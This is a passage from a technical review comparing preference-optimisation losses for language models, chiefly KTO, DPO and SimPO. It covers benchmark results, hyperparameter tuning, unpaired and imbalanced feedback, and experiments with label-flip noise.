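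BCO did better with the weights than without them on all three datasets and both models. KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three datasets. Jung and colleagues suggest that KTO may need a stronger base model when good and bad labels come from different prompts. The low learning rate could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Each part of BCO raised the win rate by less than three percentage points. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, StableLM won 12.2% of comparisons with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both.

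Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO because they knew of few other methods designed for single answers. They report that DRO with its value network significantly outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. This result may not carry over to the larger Llama and Mistral models on which KTO did best. Unlike the other models here, T5 processes the prompt with one network and generates the answer with another, and KTO showed no significant advantage over DPO on Pythia models in this size range.

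### SimPO in four settings

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with nine preference methods on four models. One of the methods, R-DPO, adds a term to DPO that discourages the model from exploiting length. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers, and the Instruct models trained on answers they had generated themselves. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

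| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and the best of the other methods by 3.6 to 4.8. KTO trailed DPO every time, by 2.0 points on Mistral-Base and 7.2 on Llama-3-Instruct.

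The results on Arena-Hard are less uniform. SimPO was 7.5 points ahead of DPO on Llama-3-Base, but only 1.2 points ahead on Llama-3-Instruct (33.8% against 32.6%), where the confidence intervals overlap heavily. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO came first with 22.6%, probably helped by its very long answers, and KTO was slightly ahead of DPO. The methods scored nearly the same on MT-Bench.

SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to be explained by luck from its larger search for settings. The researchers reported each method's best result, so SimPO had more chances of a lucky score, with 48 possible runs against 12 each for DPO and KTO. But the standard deviation of the raw win rates is only about one point. If the settings differed only by noise of that size, SimPO's best run would beat the best DPO or KTO run by about 0.6 points on average.

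### Why KTO wins in one paper and loses in the other

By chance, the two papers contain almost the same experiment. The Mistral-Base setting follows Zephyr's recipe, so both teams started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. These are their results in percent, with raw win rates for AlpacaEval 2 because the Zephyr comparison used those:

| | Before preference training | DPO | KTO |
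|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Ethayarajh and colleagues | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues | 6.2 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| GSM8K, Ethayarajh and colleagues | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| GSM8K, Meng and colleagues | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the starting scores in the two papers are nearly equal, but the order of DPO and KTO is reversed. The higher-scoring of the two methods reached 12.5% in both papers.

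The learning rate may have been too low for KTO. For every method, Meng and colleagues tried 3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6. Only the highest of these is in the range where Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO usually works best, which runs from 1e-6 to their recommended 5e-6 for models of about this size. Meng and colleagues may have had no way of knowing this, because the table of settings behind the advice includes Qwen2.5, which was released in September 2024, months after the four-model comparison. They evidently took some care over training KTO, since they thank Niklas Muennighoff, one of its inventors, for advice on it.

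Because of the mismatch, the KTO scores in the SimPO paper may not be KTO's best. But the mismatch doesn't explain the reversal. KTO's inventors ran most of their own comparisons at DPO's default learning rate, which was one of the four rates in the search, and KTO still won.

There is also little evidence that a learning rate of 5e-6 would have closed the gap on AlpacaEval 2. At that rate, Ethayarajh and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 18.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after KTO. Meng and colleagues measured 26.0% for the same model with no preference training and 33.1% after KTO at a lower rate. The two teams trained on different answers and may have set up the judge differently, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the higher rate does harm. Settling the question would require comparing KTO at 5e-6 with a well-tuned DPO run on the same data, which neither paper does.

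DPO's own tuning probably matters more. In the Zephyr experiment, DPO used default settings and gained 1.4 points. In the SimPO comparison, it was tuned over three values of β and four learning rates, and it gained 6.3 points. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β improved AlpacaEval 2 scores on Mistral-Base, and they warn that earlier work may have underestimated its baselines by tuning them too little.

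This doesn't explain why KTO's own gain fell from 6.1 points to 2.9. The optimiser changed from RMSProp to Adam. The batch size rose from 32 to 128, so one pass contained about a quarter as many updates, which at a low learning rate could easily leave KTO undertrained. The judging differed too, since KTO's inventors had GPT-4 Turbo reason step by step before choosing. Any of these changes could explain part of the drop, but nobody varied them one at a time.

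On KTO against DPO, the SimPO comparison deserves somewhat more weight. Its authors were promoting neither method, and they tuned both.

### Where the papers agree

The GSM8K rows of the same table tell a consistent story. KTO finished 13.5 points above DPO in one paper and about 17 above in the other, despite the different optimisers, batch sizes and test prompts. Meng and colleagues ran GSM8K on all their models, and later on a version of Llama-3-Instruct whose training pairs came from a stronger reward model:

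| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 66.7 |

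KTO retained more arithmetic ability than SimPO in every column, and more than DPO in every column except Mistral-Instruct. KTO and DPO effectively tied on Llama-3-Base, where KTO solved four more problems out of 1,319, and on Mistral-Instruct, where DPO's lead of 1.5 points is within the margin of error. KTO's other three leads over DPO, of 7 to 17 points, are too large to be due to chance.

SimPO lowered arithmetic scores in all five columns and did worse than DPO in two of the original four settings. It still led on AlpacaEval 2, so a team that chose a method from the chat results alone would miss these weaknesses.

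CPO and ORPO preserved arithmetic ability better than SimPO did, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the SFT term built into both methods. KTO has no such term. The researchers also suspect that the margin between the preferred and rejected answers can widen without the preferred answer becoming more likely. This would hurt most in maths, where a right answer and a wrong one can differ by a single token. They mention other possible causes, including the training data and a mismatch in how the test formats its prompts.

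On Llama-3-Instruct, KTO may preserve more arithmetic ability because it changes the model less, as both its gains in chat and its losses in maths were smaller than DPO's. That doesn't explain the result on Mistral-Base, where KTO raised the GSM8K score ten points above the starting model's. KTO seems to have improved arithmetic on that model in both papers, which a low learning rate can't do on its own.

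### Stronger labels and Gemma 2

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with a better reward model, ArmoRM. Nearly every method improved:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate, original pairs | Length-controlled, ArmoRM pairs | Raw win rate, original pairs | Raw, ArmoRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 47.5 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
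| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 40.5 | 47.5 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less when the starting model and the data are good. Some gaps did narrow, with SimPO and DPO tying on raw win rate and the spread among the four best methods on Arena-Hard falling from 3.3 points to 1.5. But SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO grew from 4.4 points to 5.5, because its answers were 11% shorter, and KTO's deficit to DPO grew from 7.2 points to 14.1.

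Better labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points and KTO's by 1.0, and Meng and colleagues don't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that this version of KTO was undertrained, since it also stayed within about two points of the original model on GSM8K. Switching reward models raised DPO's win rate by more than switching from DPO to SimPO had on the original pairs.

The inventors' last test used Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. The team again sampled answers from the model and ranked them with ArmoRM, then trained with DPO and SimPO, but reported no KTO run. The maths and knowledge scores come from a different set-up that gives the model no worked examples.

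| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| With DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| With SimPO | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

SimPO leads by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.2 on Arena-Hard. Neither method made the model worse at arithmetic this time, so preference training doesn't inevitably cause the losses seen on Llama-3. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two model families but don't identify it.

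The SimPO team then submitted its model to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th in September 2024, up from 36th for the original Gemma model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The higher ranking confirms that the training helped, as judged by human voters, but it doesn't show that SimPO helped more than DPO would have, because the team entered only its best model. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 72.4% against 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version, a much larger lead than its 25th place among human voters would suggest.

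## Independent comparisons and the choices of model developers

Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement between the KTO and SimPO papers, so an independent comparison is most informative when every method is tuned. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much tuning matters for DPO alone. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β, and tested the trained models on eleven benchmarks.

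### How much a poor setting costs

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, which means the AI judge would prefer the better model's answers about 85% of the time. DPO improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

The gaps between methods are much smaller. By the same conversion, SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct in its inventors' tests is about 30 Elo points, and DPO's lead over KTO is about 54.

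Good settings didn't always carry over to new data, either. Mahadik and colleagues replaced their main preference dataset with UltraFeedback and reran nine settings at each model size. For the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine on the main dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback.

The best learning rate also depends on the benchmark. With β at 0.01, the 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat benchmarks at a learning rate of 4e-7, and on the other benchmarks, which included maths and science, at 2e-6. A team that chooses its settings by chat scores may therefore see a drop in maths scores that a different learning rate would have reduced.

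Mahadik and colleagues trained only once with each setting, so some of the spread is due to chance, and they didn't test KTO or SimPO. Their results are still a good reason to distrust comparisons that give each method a single setting. For example, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a learning rate of 5e-7 for DPO, SimPO and KTO. That is the usual rate for DPO, but a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend for models of about 8 billion parameters.

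### Eight losses, each with its own search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) published the most carefully tuned independent comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, using eight losses that other teams had invented. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, and three or four learning rates for most. For SimPO, they tried only one learning rate on this model and fixed the target gap at 0.5 nats per token, so its score may be a little low.

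Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) compare the two answers in a pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) as pointwise, meaning they push each answer's score up or down separately, as KTO and BCO do. The classification isn't perfect, since Cal-DPO's formula also contains a comparison. The study used paired data for all eight losses.

KTO isn't among the eight, but APO-Zero is nearly the same loss:

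APO-Zero loss = −σ( β × log-ratio of preferred answer ) + σ( β × log-ratio of other answer )

If z0 is zero and both weights are 1, APO-Zero's loss equals KTO's total loss on a split pair minus 1. For the blue-sky pair with β = 0.1, KTO's two losses would then be 0.38 and 0.51, for a total of 0.89, so APO-Zero's loss is −0.11.

The researchers also trained two Qwen2.5 models on maths pairs, again with a search for each loss. These are the scores in percent, with maths averaged over six tests:

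| Loss | Compares the answers? | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Yes | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Yes | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Yes | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Yes | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | No | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | No | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Partly | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
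| ASFT | No | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this complete would happen by chance once in 70 times. But SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO and DPO's 1.7-point lead over APO-Zero could both be noise, because the confidence intervals extend nearly two points either way and don't account for differences between training runs.

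A lucky setting is unlikely to explain the split. Gorbatovski and colleagues still found it on AlpacaEval 2 when they averaged each loss's three best settings, and they found it again on both benchmarks with Mistral 7B, where they tuned SimPO more widely. It did not appear clearly with Llama 3.2 3B. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and APO-Zero had the highest score.

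Different methods again do best on chat and maths. SimPO has the highest Arena-Hard score but the lowest maths average of the pairwise losses at both sizes, even though the researchers tried eleven values of β and at least six target gaps for it in the maths experiments. The chat and maths scores come from different models, so they don't prove that improving chat made maths worse, but they are consistent with the drops in arithmetic performance that SimPO's inventors reported.

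The best settings were often far from the usual ones. SimPO's best β on maths was 20, while its inventors recommend 2.0 to 2.5. DPO's best β on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, rather than the usual 0.1.

APO-Zero's best β on that model was also 0.003, which makes its curve almost straight. An answer whose log-ratio is 50 nats from zero still gets 99% of the maximum push, compared with 3% when β is 0.1. APO-Zero's best learning rate was 3e-7, the lowest the researchers tried. The settings that did best on chat benchmarks therefore had neither the high learning rate nor the flattening curve that KTO's inventors favour.

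### Testing the comparison by itself

The losses in the table differ in several ways at once. For a cleaner test, Gorbatovski and colleagues took one way of scoring an answer and put it into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. They did this with two scores: the one from AlphaPO, a family that includes SimPO's reward as a special case, and a forward-KL score based on the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. ORPO and ASFT make a third such match, because both use the odds. These are the maths averages:

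| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version scores higher in all six comparisons. Its leads at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be noise, but its leads of 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion are larger than the reported variation between seeds. The paper lists those seeds with its settings for generating answers, so that variation may not include differences between training runs.

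The researchers' explanation is that answers to some prompts score higher overall than answers to others. This difference doesn't affect a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss keeps pushing the model to correct it, which they suggest uses up capacity the model needs for ranking difficult pairs. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it can't rank the difficult pairs anyway, so the type of loss would matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty.

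They offer this explanation after seeing where the gaps appeared, and it's hard to say in advance which tasks count as intermediate. They report some support from real data and from a toy network, but the network had at most eight hidden units, far fewer than a language model has.

For a team that already has pairs, these results favour using the comparison. They say less about user clicks.

In the same study, ORPO did worse with its single training stage than with separate SFT and preference stages. When the researchers trained it on UltraFeedback in one stage, as its inventors intended, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's preference term, it reached 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Adding a β to that term helped further in another experiment. The table of eight losses uses this modified version of ORPO, so its good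 scores there don't apply to the one-stage method.

Most of the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score when SFT used only 5 to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations. With less SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses, including SimPO.

### Model size and random seeds

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, included KTO in the comparison. Li trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes on pairs made from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, then tested them on GSM8K. Li used a learning rate of 1e-6 and a β of 0.1 for every method, rather than tuning these settings separately for each.

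The last two rows of the table add GSM8K scores from Gorbatovski and colleagues to these results. In those rows, the KTO column shows scores for APO-Zero. The strict count accepts a number only in the required format, while the flexible count also accepts one found elsewhere in the answer.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B-Instruct, strict | 19.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 26.1 |
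| 1.5B-Instruct, strict | 31.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| 3B-Instruct, strict | 10.7 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 6.9 |
| 7B-Instruct, strict | 75.8 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| 7B-Instruct, flexible | – | 85.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| 7B after SFT | 66.8 | 83.0 | 80.7 (APO-Zero) | 78.9 |
| 14B after SFT | 71.6 | 87.3 | 87.2 (APO-Zero) | 85.9 |

Li's main finding is that the ranking reverses with model size, with SimPO worst at 3 billion parameters and best at 7 billion. This holds only on the strict count. On the flexible count, SimPO is 4 points behind DPO at 7 billion parameters, the same gap that Gorbatovski and colleagues found when they tuned each method separately.

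Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to good formatting. That doesn't explain why its flexible score is lower, since a correct, well-formatted answer should pass both counts. If the flexible count takes the last number in the text, as is common, the model may have given the right answer and then kept writing, ending on a different number.

The 3-billion-parameter results also mostly reflect formatting. The untrained model scores 10.7% on the strict count but 62.9% on the flexible one. In the original runs, DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score to 42.9% and 40.6%, so training made the model worse at finding the right number.

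SimPO's settings are another problem. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the target gap is 5 nats per token, which means training aims to make the preferred answer's tokens typically about 148 times as probable as the other answer's. The largest target that SimPO's inventors used was 0.8 nats, or 2.2 times. SimPO's poor results on the smaller models are therefore weak evidence of how it performs at its recommended settings.

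KTO and DPO had more ordinary settings, and the differences between them were small. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO beat DPO with all three random seeds, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. In a larger set of runs, which covered 20 loss functions with five seeds each, KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%. These results are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 2.5 points in DPO's favour to 4 in KTO's. At 7 billion parameters, KTO trailed DPO by 3.6 points on the strict count and 2.5 on the flexible one, but a software error had made the repeated runs identical, so there was effectively only one run of each method.

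None of these results resembles the 13.5-point lead on GSM8K in the KTO paper, but that lead came from a weaker model trained on general chat data, whereas Li trained directly on maths.

Li's evidence isn't strong enough to support the conclusion that none of the 19 alternatives improves on DPO. ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher than DPO with a p-value of 0.013, but Li had set a stricter threshold of 0.0026 to account for the 19 comparisons. With five runs per method and standard deviations of around 2 points, a real 4-point improvement would often fail that test. In addition, 12 of the 20 loss functions ended training with exactly the same loss value under all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the varying accuracies reported for them.

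The choice of loss made almost no difference outside GSM8K. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were within half a point of each other at 1.5 billion parameters and within 0.7 points at 7 billion. The gaps are probably small more because the models were trained only on school-level maths than because the losses are similar.

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO took about 330 minutes, DPO 360 and KTO 460. KTO was probably slower because it makes an extra pass to estimate z0.

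Two older studies are less useful for ranking the methods. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and found that a small part of the training data often gave nearly the full benefit. Preference training improved maths but did little for complex reasoning. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study used a fixed β and one model size, and Li adds that it didn't repeat runs with different seeds. RainbowPO separates SimPO's components, but it isn't an independent comparison because it also proposes a method that combines such components.

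### KTO and SimPO on longer sequences

*CaveBench* (2026) contains a direct comparison of KTO and SimPO with two seeds each. The benchmark tests physical reasoning, and a model must get a whole sequence of events right to score. These are the averages of the two runs on Qwen3.5-9B, in percent:

| Events in the sequence | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
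| 4 | 56.0 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 31.8 | 14.5 |
| Overall | 57.2 | 49.1 |

KTO matches or slightly beats SimPO on sequences of up to three events, but trails it by about 17 points on longer ones. Scores vary by at most 6.5 points between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Tuning still could, because repeating a run with a new seed doesn't show how KTO would do at another learning rate.

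This may be because long answers reach the flat parts of KTO's curve sooner, whereas SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length. If longer sequences of events need longer answers, a model trained with KTO would learn less from them. Training with a lower β, which makes the curve flatten more slowly, could test this idea.

### What developers used

A developer's choice of loss shows that the loss worked well enough with that team's data and software, but not that the alternatives were worse. Showing that would require results for the losses the team tried and rejected, which few reports include.

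*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, does describe some of its trials. The developers tried DPO, SimPO and DPO with SimPO's length normalisation on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of their model. They also tried PPO, with a reward model trained on the same dataset. The settings mattered a great deal for length-normalised DPO:

| Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
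|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Scores with the same loss vary by 10.5 points. Stopping after one pass instead of three adds 3.9 points, so a rival method's lead of that size might come from a better training schedule. The developers then trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models with DPO. Training the smaller one took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs.

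Some open developers were still using DPO in 2025. That year, the Olmo team released a preference dataset called Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which Mahadik and colleagues used as their main training data.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, ends instead with reinforcement learning against an existing reward model, with a penalty for excessive length. The developers took prompts from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preference pairs, but used its answers and labels only to analyse the dataset. Pairwise comparisons may still have influenced the result indirectly, because the report treats the reward model's scores as Bradley-Terry scores, which usually come from training on pairs.

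Li's results suggest one reason to accept the extra work. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of reinforcement learning on newly generated answers reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 51.2% for KTO and 49.1% for DPO, and used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO. A program can check GSM8K answers, but not the open-ended answers that the last stage of *Rufus-Air* is for, so that stage's result depends on the reward model. When the developers tried prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward model had trouble scoring the answers reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

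## Experiments that change the data

The comparisons so far mostly tested different losses on the same data. Real feedback can be lopsided, unpaired or wrong, so some researchers vary the data while keeping the loss fixed.

### Far more bad answers than good

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B with KTO after randomly discarding some of the good answers. In the most extreme run, they dropped 90% of them, which left ten bad answers for every good one. They gave bad answers a weight of 1 and good answers a weight of 13.33, so the weighted ratio of good to bad was 4 to 3, which is within the range their balancing rule allows. KTO still beat DPO trained on the full dataset.

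That result is less impressive because DPO barely improved models of this size in the same paper. Randomly discarding answers also creates a mild kind of imbalance, because the good and bad answers still come from the same mix of prompts, which may not be true of user clicks.

The 4 to 3 ratio worked best whichever label was rarer. On UltraFeedback, the best ratio was 1 to 1, so the weight after the same 90% cut would be 10 instead of 13.33.

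Jindal and colleagues ran a similar test on their diffusion language model using kto-mix-14k, a dataset of about 13,500 labelled answers. They removed either good or bad answers and weighted the two groups equally. Removing good answers hurt the model much more than removing bad ones.

The two results are compatible because KTO's inventors tested whether the model still beat DPO, while Jindal and colleagues measured how much performance it lost. Weights can restore the total influence of the good answers but not their variety, since an answer that counts 13 times is still only one example.

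### One answer per prompt

When KTO trains on split pairs, it sees both answers to every prompt, so it might secretly benefit from the pairing. To check this, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 then compared each Mistral-7B model's answers with the SFT targets:

| Model | Win rate, in percent |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before preference training | 52.5 |
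| DPO | 60.0 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1 |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned version | 62.1 |

The 3.1-point lead over DPO is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that removing the pairing and most of the data did little harm to KTO's performance.

The UltraFeedback results support the same conclusion. KTO averaged 39.7% over six tests when trained on one answer from each pair and 39.9% when trained on both, while DPO averaged 36.1%. With one answer instead of both, KTO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 12.5% to 11.6%, but its TydiQA score rose from 31.2% to 37.7%.

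These experiments remove the other answer, but someone still labelled the remaining one by comparing it with another answer. The experiments therefore can't show how well KTO learns from user clicks.

### Good answers only

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on good answers alone, the same data that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would use. With β at 0.01, KTO averaged 29.6% over the same six tests, compared with 29.7% for SFT.

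With no bad labels, KTO is so close to SFT because every push raises an answer's probability, and the pushes are nearly equal in size. At a β of 0.01, an answer 50 nats from the reference point still gets 94% of the maximum push, so KTO raises all the answers almost equally, as SFT does.

With β at 0.1, the average rose to 31.1%, but all of that gain came from GSM8K. KTO scored 12.5% on it and SFT only 1.0%, a score so low that the fine-tuned model may have failed to format its answers correctly. On the other five tests, SFT was slightly ahead on average. A team with only good answers therefore has little reason to choose KTO over SFT.

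### Turning scores and pairs into labels

Most labels in these experiments began as pairs or scores, and the conversion determines what "bad" means. Suppose a rater scores answers out of 10, and a trainer either splits each pair into a good and a bad answer or counts every score above 5 as good:

| Scores of the two answers | Labels after splitting the pair | Labels with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
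| 9 and 8 | Good and bad | Both good |
| 9 and 2 | Good and bad | Good and bad |
| 3 and 2 | Good and bad | Both bad |

Splitting marks the answer that scored 8 as bad and the one that scored 3 as good. A threshold labels both sensibly but discards the information that 9 is better than 8. It also brings back the problem of easy and hard prompts, because an easy prompt may have only good answers. A threshold can produce any ratio of good to bad labels, whereas splitting always produces equal numbers.

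Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a threshold to turn numerical scores into good-or-bad labels, and giving more weight to answers that score far from it. They expect that a subtler way of converting pairs would beat simply splitting them, but they leave it to future work. Another option is to keep the scores, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) does by adding ratings to DPO. It reports high win rates over other methods on three models, although the method's inventors ran these tests.

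Jindal and colleagues roughly measured how bad the "bad" answers are by asking an AI judge to compare the answers in their test data with those of the untrained diffusion model. On UltraFeedback, the answers labelled good won 61.6% of comparisons and those labelled bad won 40.0%. On kto-mix-14k, the figures were 70.1% and 47.3%. Many answers labelled bad were therefore about as good as what the model already wrote, but KTO still lowered their probability.

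Making the rejected answers worse seems to help. *SeaPO* (2025) inserts errors into answers so that the rejected one in each pair is clearly wrong. In the original data, both answers could be correct, particularly when the rejected one was picked at random from the three remaining answers. DPO gained almost 4 points from the altered data, and KTO did better still. On the original data, KTO improved results modestly, while DPO's results were slightly unstable. This fits the idea that KTO tolerates poor labels, but the experiment didn't test it at a known rate of label errors.

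### Flipping labels at a known rate

A cleaner test of noise is to flip the labels on a fixed share of the data before training. In theory, KTO should respond to random flips as it does to contradictory preferences. With equal weights and a share ε of wrong labels, its update keeps 1 − 2ε of the size it would have with correct labels, which is 60% with 20% flips and 20% with 40% flips. Random flips should therefore slow KTO's training but not change its direction.

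DPO instead stops where σ(margin) equals 1 − ε. Two variants try to correct for this. Write L for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L_swapped for the loss with its labels exchanged:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L + ε × L_swapped

rDPO loss = ( (1 − ε) × L − ε × L_swapped ) / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO trusts every label a little less. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of the flipped pairs, so that on average its loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For the blue-sky pair, L is 0.49 and L_swapped is 0.94. With ε at 0.2, DPO's weight of 0.39 on the pair falls to 0.19 under cDPO and rises to 0.72 under rDPO. The larger push makes up for the wrong pairs, which push the other way.

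rDPO needs to know ε in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most human annotation. The two names are also easy to confuse: *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) has one of the more careful flip tests, with ten random seeds for each result. These are the win rates on Anthropic-HH, in percent:

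| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 |

Neither correction helped, including on UltraFeedback, where DPO fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. The sigmoid loss did better. It replaces DPO's −log σ with 1 − σ, which is KTO's curve applied to the margin of a pair. It leads DPO by 2.5 points when 40% of the labels are flipped, but it already leads by 1.3 points with clean labels, so only about half of the 2.5-point lead comes from coping with noise.

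Longer training may explain why rDPO helps in some studies. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a judge to compare each model with one trained by DPO for two passes on clean labels. After one pass at the highest flip rate, DPO, rDPO and cDPO were nearly tied, winning 26.4%, 26.8% and 25.7% of comparisons. After two passes, rDPO won 40.0%, DPO 34.5% and cDPO 29.9%. A policy that has changed very little is still far from the point where flipped labels would stop it from changing further, so rDPO has little to correct.

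The effect of label noise on DPO also varies widely. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's results by 16 to 19 points in four settings, roughly three times the drop on Anthropic-HH in the table. Dr.DPO, a variant that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, dropped by 4 to 12 points. It was also the strongest existing method in the safety tests of *CompassDPO* (2026), which flipped up to 30% of labels, though that paper's own method beat it.

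But random flips are the easy case. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also flips labels according to the answers' length. These are the percentages of pairs that Pythia-2.8B's implicit reward ranked correctly after training on Anthropic-HH:

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
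| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

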